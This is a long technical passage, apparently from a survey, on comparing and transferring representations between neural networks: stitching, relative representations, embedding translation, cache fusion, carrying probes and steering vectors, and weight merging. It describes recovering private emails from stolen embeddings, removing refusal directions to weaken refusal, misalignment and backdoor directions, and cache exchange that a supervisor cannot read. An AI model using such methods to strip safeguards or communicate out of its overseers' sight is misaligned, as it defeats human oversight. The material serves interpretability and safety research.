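The way researchers fit the map is partly to blame. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare two objectives:

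- Task loss matching minimises the error of the stitched network's final answers.
- Direct matching minimises ‖s(x) − y‖, the distance between the converted activation and the one the receiving network computes for the same input.

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each method would find a layer to be more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. Direct matching passed every time, but task loss matching passed for only 64% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. They argue that maps trained on the task produce activations that lead to the right answer but are unlike any the receiving network normally computes. Direct matching should also prevent the result with colours, since the digit network's own activation for a red patch need not correspond to any particular digit.

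*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) instead attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring invariances, the changes in input that a network disregards. It proposes counting two networks as similar only if they are compatible backward as well as forward. A failed stitch is also inconclusive, because a better map may exist. A successful stitch therefore shows that one network can use another's activations for a task, but not that the two represent the same things.

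### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Researchers can avoid fitting a map if they describe activations in a way that does not depend on the model's coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose k reference inputs, called anchors, and run both models on them. If e(x) is a model's activation for input x, the relative representation of x is

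r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k))),

where cos is the cosine similarity and a₁ to a_k are the anchors.

In the example above, the first and third sentences can serve as anchors. Their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. The new sentence has the activation (0.9, −0.4) in A and (0.4, 0.9) in B, but its relative representation is (0.91, −0.41) in both. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the space preserves cosines, but stretching it along one direction changes them. Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows such stretching even between models with identical outputs. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses whitening, which can compensate for stretching by rescaling activations to vary equally in every direction.

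A classifier trained on relative representations can accept input from any model that has processed matching anchors. Moschella and colleagues trained one to tell positive from negative product reviews in English, then connected it to models for other languages, using translated reviews as anchors. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 100.

| Language model | Ordinary activations | Relative representations |
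|---|---|---|
| English (no change) | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

The classifier had never received a Spanish, French or Japanese review. Results were worse on finer distinctions. When Moschella and colleagues swapped language models of different designs, the score for predicting the exact star rating fell from 48.9 to 33.2. With image models, replacing the front part of the network could lower the score on ImageNet's thousand classes by 30 points or more.

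### Translating embeddings without paired inputs

Anchors are still paired data, since both models must process the same inputs or translations of them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that needs no paired data. It works on text embeddings, each of which is a single vector representing a whole text. Search systems store embeddings in databases and compare them to find related documents. Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who has stolen such a database but has neither the documents nor the model that produced the embeddings.

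Each model's embeddings form a cloud that is dense in some places and sparse in others. If two models produce clouds of nearly the same irregular shape, there may be only one good way to lay one over the other. (Perfectly round clouds would match in any rotation.) To find it, vec2vec trains an input adapter A and an output adapter B for each model and a network T that both share. The translation of an embedding u from model 1 to model 2 is

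F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))),

and F₂ translates in the other direction. Training has four aims:

- Other networks, trained to spot translations, should be unable to distinguish them from genuine embeddings.
- An embedding that passes through T and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- An embedding translated to the other model and back should also return unchanged, so F₂(F₁(u)) ≈ u.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

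Jha and colleagues trained each vec2vec translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, using different texts for each model. They then translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the target model came from the same text. It did in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. Some of the highest scores are weak evidence that translation works, because models built on the same base were already compatible without it. But vec2vec also scored at least 82% on pairs of models with different bases, where untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

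The translators were trained on encyclopedia-style text and did much worse on medical records. For pairs of models built on different base models, they found the right record between 1% and 60% of the time. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model and 1% with 10,000. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the networks with linear transformations.

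Translating stolen embeddings into those of a known model makes them readable, because existing tools can recover text from the known model's embeddings. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and applied such a tool. The recovered text was far from exact, but for the best pairs of models, a language model judged that it revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, including names, dates and a lunch order. In a companion test, they used translated embeddings of medical records to rank 2,673 disease descriptions. When the models were built on different base models, a correct description appeared in the top ten for 9% to 36% of records. A company that stores embeddings of private documents therefore cannot assume that an attacker needs its model to extract information from them.

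### Using another model's output layer

Generating text is a harder test of a map, because errors can accumulate from one token to the next. Gorbett and Jana convert a source model's last activation into a target model's space, then use the target's final matrix to choose the next token. The source does all the processing before the conversion, and neither model is trained further. They fit the map by least squares on 4,000 examples, with λ = 0.0001.

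A classifier trained on one model's embeddings kept most of its accuracy when given another model's embeddings, converted by the map. On the four datasets in the main comparison, accuracy usually fell by less than 3 percentage points, and the largest drop was from 97.0% to 91.2%.

Text generation worked for only some of the 34 pairs they tried, and the rest produced incoherent text. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. Successful pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own. Even the best pair wrote only somewhat better than a very small Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which scored 4.0 on its own. The best predictor of success was how often the two models split text into the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.90 across 23 pairs. This fits Roeder and colleagues' argument, which relies on two models assigning probabilities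 to the same tokens. Source models with about a billion parameters or fewer failed even when the tokens matched perfectly.

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy depended mainly on the source model. Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% correctly alone and 68% through the output matrix of Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model. Gemma scored 22% alone and 21% through Qwen's matrix. Gorbett and Jana conclude that transfer works better from strong models to weak ones. But a weak source could hardly have answered well through any output matrix, so comparing each result with the source's own score is fairer. Compared with its own score, Llama 3 8B lost 10 points through Qwen's matrix in one test and none in another.

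They also report that the method fails at earlier layers, with 0% accuracy for activations converted from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. They take this as evidence that the models share the form of their outputs rather than their reasoning. However, they sent these converted activations straight to the target's final matrix, skipping the layers that would normally process them. The matrix might have failed on the target's own middle-layer activations too. A better test would feed the converted activation into the middle of the target and run its remaining layers, as in stitching.

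### Models that exchange internal states

Several language models working on one problem usually exchange text. The sender must write its message one token at a time, and the receiver must then process it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, have models pass internal states instead. As a transformer reads, it stores the attention keys and values for every token in each layer, so that it does not have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. Both models read the question, and a trained network called a fuser adds information from the sender's cache to the receiver's. If C_n is the receiver's cache at layer n and S_m is the sender's cache at the corresponding layer m, the receiver continues with

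C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m),

where F_n is the fuser for that layer. A learned switch can turn it off in layers where it does not help. Layers correspond by counting back from the last, so the two models may differ in depth.

Fu and colleagues freeze both models and train only the fuser, on 500,000 examples, to improve the receiver's predictions. For a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters and a sender with 0.5 billion, the fuser had 478 million, nearly as many as the sender. With three different senders, accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points over the receiver alone, and by 3 to 5 points over exchanging text. In a timed comparison with the 0.5-billion-parameter sender, passing caches took 0.45 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for passing text, mostly because the sender did not have to write a message.

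A control experiment shows that the sender contributes less than these gains suggest. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

| Method | Parameters trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | None | 36.95% |
| Receiver alone, fine-tuned on the same data | 596 million | 41.52% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 42.60% |
| Fused cache from a copy of the receiver | 529 million | 46.41% |
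| Fused cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 478 million | 47.95% |

Fusing the receiver's cache with that of an identical copy accounts for most of the improvement, although the copy adds no new knowledge. Using a different model as the sender adds only about 1.5 points. Fusing with the copy also works better than receiving text from the other model, so the advantage over text may come largely from training the fuser, since the models that exchanged text had no comparable training. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with a converted version of the sender's, instead of adding to it, accuracy fell to 20.7%, so the receiver evidently still needs its own cache.

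Each pair of models needs a separate fuser for each direction, so ten models that all send to one another would need 90 fusers. Fu and colleagues describe scaling beyond pairs as an open problem. They note that a much weaker sender can mislead the receiver, as it can when sending text.

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents CacheFuse, a method that needs no training and takes a weighted average of the two models' caches. This improved the receiver's answers, sometimes beyond what either model achieved alone, and substantially shortened the wait for the first token. The improvement is surprising because separately trained models generally use unrelated coordinates. CacheFuse requires caches of the same dimensions, and it was tested only on Qwen3 models that share a tokenizer, so the result may not hold for other model families.

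A person supervising models that exchange text can read the messages. When models exchange caches instead, the supervisor sees the question and the final answer but can't read what passed between the models, because a cache is a large set of unlabelled numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the absence of explicit text could improve privacy. The results of Jha and colleagues give reason to doubt that unreadable vectors protect their contents from a determined attacker, but they do little to help a supervisor follow the exchange as it happens. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders might be able to describe caches, but researchers would have to adapt them first, and the descriptions would still contain the kinds of errors and omissions found in descriptions of ordinary activations.

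## Moving probes, steering vectors and sparse dictionaries to another model

Maps convert whole activations, but most probes and steering vectors depend on a single direction. A map may preserve the direction that a particular probe reads even if it misses half of the variation in the target model's activations, or lose that direction despite predicting most activations well. Researchers therefore judge a transferred tool by how well it works in the target model, usually compared with the same kind of tool built there from scratch.

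### Converting a direction

Suppose one map estimates model B's activation from model A's as y ≈ xW + b, and another, fitted in the opposite direction, estimates x ≈ yV + c. A steering vector v is a change to an activation. Changing x to x + v changes the estimate of y by vW, because the offset b cancels, so the steering vector for B is vW. A probe p computes the score x · p. To get the same score from B's activation, one replaces x with yV + c:

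(yV + c) · p = y · (pVᵀ) + c · p.

The probe for B is therefore pVᵀ, with its threshold shifted by c · p.

The rules for converting steering vectors and probes give the same vector if the two models' representations differ only by a rotation, but they can give different vectors if one representation is stretched relative to the other. Suppose A represents a sentence as (s, f) and B represents it as (s, 3f). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). The probe (1, 1), which returns s + f in A, becomes (1, 1/3), because s + (1/3)(3f) = s + f. Using the converted steering vector as a probe would return s + 9f instead.

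Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), scaled to length 1,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within the two groups. With a very large λ, w is the difference of means. A smaller λ reduces the weight of directions along which activations vary for other reasons. In three models and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best at a smaller λ than steering did. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

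Another option is to keep the tool in its original model and move the activations instead. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps an activation into the model that has the steering vector, applies the vector there, and maps the resulting change back. This requires two conversions for each activation, but in principle it also works for tools more complicated than a single direction.

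### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved tools between 11 open chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can serve as the source for the ten others, which gives 110 ordered pairs. They built three tools in each source:

- A refusal direction, the average activation for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
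- A correctness direction, the activation for a question with its correct answer minus the average for the same question with wrong answers, averaged over 50 questions. It chooses the candidate answer with the largest dot product.
- A sentiment probe, the difference of means between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

To move a tool to another model, they convert the source model's activations for these examples and recompute the differences from the converted activations. This uses labels only in the source model, and they fit the map between the models on unlabeled prompts.

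They measure success by recovery,

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E is the tool's effect in the target, "native" refers to the target's own tool, and E₀ is the result with no tool. For example, Llama-3.1-8B picks the right answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 34% of the time when judged by its output probabilities and 78% with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that scored 67% would have a recovery of (67 − 34) / (78 − 34) = 75%.

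The table gives the averages. ARC is a set of school science questions. The last column is the probe's accuracy, which is 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
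| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: a random source direction, carried by the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The refusal results cover 100 pairs because Mistral-7B refused too few requests to serve as a target. The large negative numbers for ARC look worse than they are because the models already answer well over half of these questions correctly without a tool, so a direction that makes their answers random lowers accuracy far below the starting point.

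The random controls show that the tools' effects depend on their particular directions. A refusal direction carried by the first map had about half of the native effect, and a random direction carried in the same way had none. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised average recovery for refusal to 102%. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs with different random draws of prompts, but only 44% in the worst run. Armstrong and colleagues compared carried and native directions at one steering strength for each target. Over the full range of strengths, with the larger set of added prompts, carried directions recovered 95%, so the average above 100% doesn't mean that they are better than native ones.

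Model family and size made little difference to refusal steering once the map's data included suitable prompts. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter model steered a 70-billion-parameter model with 101% recovery, and the reverse transfer gave 96%. Source size mattered more on ARC, where models with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more on average as sources, while results for the two smallest sources ranged from −25% to 89% across targets.

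### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how well the prompts used to fit the map cover the tool. Let X be the table of the source's activations for those prompts, with the column averages subtracted. Along each of its principal axes, the activations have a sum of squares sᵢ. Fitting with a penalty λ multiplies the tool's component along that axis by

sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ)

before converting it. Components along which the prompts vary a lot survive almost intact, and components along which they do not vary disappear. For a tool δ, the coverage score is the fraction of its length that remains:

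c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

Suppose that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, with matrix A, plus an offset and random noise. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the greatest length A can give a vector of length 1. The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when A shrinks the tool much more than other directions.

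For example, suppose the source and target spaces are identical, so κ = 1, and the tool is δ = (1, 1). The prompts have a sum of squares of 9 along the first axis and 0 along the second, and λ = 1. The tool's first component is multiplied by 9/10 and its second by 0, which gives a carried tool of (0.9, 0). Its coverage is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, and its angle with (1, 1) is 45 degrees, within the bound of about 50 degrees. The loss of the second component matters, but the shrinkage of the first from 1 to 0.9 would not, because researchers rescale the direction before using it. If a few more prompts raise the second sum of squares from 0 to 1, the carried tool becomes (0.9, 0.5) and the angle falls to 16 degrees. This helps explain how adding 32 prompts to 5,400 others could matter so much.

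Across all pairs and maps, coverage correlated with recovery, with rank correlations of about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. Coverage requires no labels from the target model, so a researcher can calculate it before trying the tool there.

A map can transfer a tool poorly even when the map's prompts cover the right subject. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, while the map's data contained only questions.

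Coverage also explains why earlier maps between models failed on a new kind of problem. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps between 20 pairs of models and measured the fraction of variance they explained, R². When the maps were fitted and tested on the same kind of problem, R² was 0.50 for verbal reasoning and 0.40 for mathematics. When they were fitted on one kind and tested on the other, R² averaged −3.83, far worse than always predicting the average activation. They concluded that models represent each domain in its own subspace.

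Armstrong and colleagues later found the same failures but traced them to the data. Maps fitted on one of nine domains had an average R² of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine did about as well in each domain as the single-domain maps (0.47 on average), so one linear map can work for every domain included in its data. But a map fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, with an R² of −0.62.

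The proof assumes a linear relation between the spaces, but the best linear maps explain only about half of the variance. More flexible maps explained just 5 percentage points more, so a nonlinear relation is probably not the main reason for the rest. The coverage score also cannot be used to choose the best source for a given target, because under a fixed map it was unrelated to differences between pairs in refusal recovery (a correlation of −0.05). To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues insert converted activations into the target and measure how much its predictions change. When the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, choosing the source with the smallest change raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best possible choice.

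### When a carried tool saves labels

Researchers who can run the target model could also build the tool on it directly instead of moving one from another model. The next table compares the options when each has the same prompts from the target. When they had no labels, Armstrong and colleagues used the axis along which the activations vary most. The last row gives accuracy relative to the target's own probe, in percentage points.

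| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 prompts of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Correctness on ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |

Transferring a refusal direction to a target model provides evidence that the two models refuse in a similar way. It saves no work, however, because anyone who can collect harmful and harmless prompts already has the labels needed to build a direction for the target. Removing the transferred direction also weakens refusal, but someone with white-box access to the target could find and remove its own direction instead.

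For correctness and sentiment, carrying a tool over from another model can replace labels. Neither concept is the most prominent feature of the target's activations, so a tool built there without labels misses it. On ARC, the carried direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions, though a new tool was better when the target had plenty of labels. A sentiment probe carried with the help of ten unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews. An auditor would benefit most from carrying a tool when labels are expensive, such as when experts must supply them.

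### Earlier and conflicting results

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) had already transferred steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to remove backdoors and to make models refuse harmful prompts. They fitted their maps on data from the same task, so we would expect the transfer to work if it depends on how well the fitting data cover the task.

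Syed (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to write insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115, and in three of the four models the control directions had little effect. Subtracting a direction taken from another model helped in six of the 12 ordered pairs of models, reducing such answers by 13 to 46. But in all six, a random vector of the same length achieved at least half the reduction.

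The length of the vectors may account for this. In Llama, for example, random vectors had almost no effect when they were as long as the model's own direction, but a large effect when they were as long as the one carried from Qwen. The carried vectors were therefore probably much longer than the models' own, and a long enough vector in any direction can stop a model from writing code. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by scaling every direction to the same length. Syed also fitted each map on only 115 prompts and worked at the last layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fit worse than at middle depth.

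Syed's transferred directions did better as probes. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they separated the activations of normal and misaligned models with 72% to 93% accuracy. However, the results for all three transfers into Gemma mean little, because their confidence intervals had lower ends between 4% and 20% and upper ends at 97%.

Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that probes transfer more reliably than steering vectors. They fitted maps between models from three families on 12,800 neutral texts, none about the concepts. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the measures, because AUROC changes little once a probe is nearly perfect. On a scale without this ceiling, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and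 beat steering vectors in nine of the 12 comparisons.

Armstrong and colleagues got similar figures with maps fitted on ordinary questions. Steering recovered 54% of its effect, and the sentiment probe kept about 80% of its above-chance accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained less variance on texts about the concepts (0.13 to 0.47) than on neutral texts (0.48 to 0.70), so adding unlabelled texts about the concepts might have improved the steering vectors too.

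Studies also disagree about whether model size affects transfer. Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) concluded that transfer works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. Armstrong and colleagues found no such decline, as their two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering. Agarwal's experiment may have been too insensitive to settle the matter. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0% over 20 ordered pairs of five models, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline, and the advantage was not statistically significant. The targets' own vectors beat the baseline by only about 2 points, which left very little effect for transferred vectors to recover.

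Steering vectors for different languages can transfer unevenly between the same two models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for individual languages between Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The smaller model's own vector for Bulgarian worked 31% of the time, compared with 1% for the transferred one. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages more common in web text transferred better. A plausible cause is that a general collection of text contains little Bulgarian.

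Generic data can be enough in other cases. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fitted maps on 3,000 ordinary photographs, without using the emotion vectors to be transferred or their labels. For pairs that included Ministral-3, the maps restored the transferred vectors' ability to steer towards particular emotions, even when the vectors came from text. Mapping did not help every pair, and a transferred vector could be effective while pointing in a noticeably different direction from the target model's own vector.

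### Models with a common origin

Fine-tuning leaves nearly all of a model's coordinates in place, so a tool made for one model often works on a related model without any mapping between them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. Syed notes that removing this direction also suppressed misaligned behaviour in versions trained with other settings. Working with Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026) added such a direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the source, and 2.8% of its answers became misaligned.

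Even when two models' coordinates match, their later layers may use a direction differently. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controlled cognitive biases, such as neglect of base rates, in an instruction-tuned model, but it did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to write out long reasoning. They used the same steering protocol for both models, so a different strength or a direction applied during the reasoning might have worked better.

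Armstrong and colleagues used maps even between closely related models, such as a base model and its chat version. When the data used to fit the map included suitable prompts, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools kept 93% to 101% of their effect after transfer in either direction, and the ARC tool kept 61% to 92%.

### Sparse dictionaries

An SAE has to work on the whole activation, so moving one is more demanding. Each row of its encoder reads a feature from the activation, as a probe does, and each column of its decoder is a direction, like a steering vector. The encoder must therefore follow the rule for probes and the decoder the rule for steering. If M estimates the target's activations from the source's and N estimates the source's from the target's, both multiplying from the left, the weights become

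W_enc′ = W_enc N, W_dec′ = M W_dec,

with the offsets absorbed into the SAE's own. This is equivalent to converting the target's activation into the source's space, running the SAE there, and converting the result back. Even a perfect SAE would return only what survives this round trip. Chen and colleagues, who moved SAEs between models of different sizes in the same family, trained the two maps together so that each would undo the other.

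*VERS* (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder, which reconstructs whole activations as a sparse dictionary does, on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. It then used a pair of linear maps to apply the autoencoder to Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion. The fraction of variance explained fell from 0.632 in the small model to between 0.334 and 0.386 in the larger ones, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. A single steering direction from the same small model transferred much better. It shortened the written reasoning of every larger model, up to one with 235 billion parameters, although the researchers tuned its strength for each. Steering can work with a less accurate map because the map only has to be accurate along one direction, rather than almost everywhere as the autoencoder requires.

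If two models are similar enough, a rotation is enough to map one model's activations to the other's, as it was for McCann's models, which differed only in their random starting point. Researchers can find the best rotation R from paired activations X and Y. They decompose XᵀY into UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and D is diagonal, and set R = UVᵀ. Unlike a map fitted with a penalty, a rotation preserves the length of a direction that the paired activations cover poorly, but it may point that direction the wrong way.

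*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies this to vectors from the Jacobian lens. Each vector stands for a known word, so the two models' dictionaries already match. The researchers fitted the rotation on some concepts and tested whether it also mapped others that shared no word stem with the first group. They report that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. The receiving models included image classifiers and an image generator.

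An SAE can also be reused unchanged on a closely related model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) applied SAEs trained on original models to compressed versions of those models. One test altered features expected to control one attribute, then checked whether that attribute changed and another stayed the same. In six such comparisons on the residual stream, the original SAE scored higher than a newly trained one in three and lower in three. The same should hold for a base model and its chat version, except that the base model's SAE cannot contain features for concepts that arose only in fine-tuning.

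### Dictionaries trained on several models

Instead of moving a dictionary, researchers can train one for both models from the start. A crosscoder takes activations h_A and h_B for the same input and computes a single list of features:

z = σ(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A, ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error in both models plus a penalty that grows with each feature's activation and the lengths of its two decoder vectors. If a feature helps reconstruct only one model's activations, the penalty shrinks its vector in the other model. For example, a feature whose vectors have length 1 in A and 0.05 in B belongs almost entirely to A. A feature whose vectors have similar lengths is shared, and its vector in one model corresponds to its vector in the other.

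This makes crosscoders useful for comparing models without deciding in advance what to look for. Comparisons of models from different developers have isolated features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Changing the features' activations changed the models' answers accordingly. Syed mentions that earlier work also used a crosscoder to transfer a steering vector for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) between Llama and Qwen models, but did not test it against random controls. Syed's own transferred directions failed that test.

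A universal SAE has a separate encoder for each model and trains each list of features to reconstruct the activations of all the models. If the activation comes from model m, the error to minimise is

Σₙ ‖hₙ − (Dₙ z + bₙ)‖², where z = σ(E_m h_m + b_m).

Once a universal SAE is trained, a user can run it on one model at a time, whereas the crosscoder described above needs activations from both models. The universal SAE favours features the models share, because a feature that exists in only one model does not help to reconstruct the others. A crosscoder suits an auditor looking for differences.

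Both methods require new training to add a model. As with ordinary SAEs, their features may also depend on the random seed, so a feature that appears in only one model is worth checking in a second training run.

### Tools that remain untested

Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether their maps can transfer SAE features or circuits. A circuit is harder to transfer than a direction because it consists of connections between particular heads or neurons across several layers, while a map of the residual stream matches what two models represent at one depth. Two models can also compute the same thing with different components, and they may have different numbers of layers.

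The three transferred tools concern properties that ordinary prompts readily bring out, and each worked well in its own model. A lie detector that fails on unfamiliar data in the source model would presumably still fail after a perfect transfer. Choosing data that covers a tool also depends on knowing which prompts activate it. An auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot include suitable prompts when building the map, so the transfer may lose a direction for that backdoor without any sign that it is missing.

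## Reusing weights: merging, adapters and distillation

A probe or dictionary transferred from one model to another helps people interpret the second model, but does not teach it anything the first has learned. To transfer what the first model has learned, developers can combine the two models' weights or train the second model on the first one's outputs. Combining weights is more direct, but it works only when the two models' weights correspond. Developers can therefore apply any weight change in one model to an identical copy, but when the models have different designs, they can usually only train one on the other's outputs.

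### Identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, notes that many copies of one digital network can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by exchanging the changes to their weights. People have to teach through words and examples because no two brains have the same connections.

Developers rely on this kind of sharing when they train a network on several processors. Each processor holds a copy with the same weights θ and computes the gradient g of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, on its own batch of data. All n copies then make the same update,

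θ ← θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)/n,

where η is the step size. If the batches are equally large, this is exactly the update that a single network would make from all the data. For example, if two copies have a weight of 2 and gradients of 0.4 and −0.2, both change the weight to 1.9 when η = 1. The equivalence holds only while all copies compute their gradients at the same weights. Copies that train separately for many steps become different models.

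### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned from one base have drifted apart in this way, but usually not far. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, reuse the difference between tuned and base weights, which they call the task vector τ. Anyone with the base model can add task vectors to it or subtract them:

θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …),

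where the scale λ is chosen on held-out data. With one task vector and λ = 1, this simply gives back the fine-tuned model.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures. Adding two task vectors produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the two specialised models' accuracy, and the best model made by adding all eight reached 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted that task vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the share only to 1.8%, and subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

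Combining task vectors can also adapt a model to a task that has no labelled data. To classify Yelp reviews by sentiment without Yelp labels, Ilharco and colleagues took the task vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added the vector learned from unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the one learned from unlabelled Amazon text. A small model reached 89.9% accuracy this way, compared with 88.6% after training on Amazon labels alone and 91.1% after training on Yelp labels.

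### When a straight line joins two models

It is not obvious that weights halfway between two good models should also make a good model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Researchers check this by measuring the loss L along the straight line between models A and B. The barrier is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)].

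If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and averaging them does no harm. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this commonly happens when the models share an early part of their training or their weights have been aligned.

Models fine-tuned from one base share their pretraining. *Model soups* (2022) exploits this by averaging the weights of models that differ only in their fine-tuning settings, which can improve accuracy without making the result slower to run. Averaging does not always help, even with a common base. Models fine-tuned with a high learning rate ended up far from the base, and the procedure for choosing which models to average often rejected them. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) helps explain why adding task vectors works. When two task vectors are added to a base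 model, the resulting model's activations at each layer are approximately a combination of those of the two models with one task vector each.

Task vectors interfere when they change the same weight in opposite directions. If one task raises a weight by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.3, the sum raises it by 0.1, which may suit neither task. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were usually almost perpendicular, which may be why so many could be added together. A later method, TIES-Merging, is designed to remove the remaining conflicts. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, finds the prevailing sign for each weight, and discards changes with the opposite sign.

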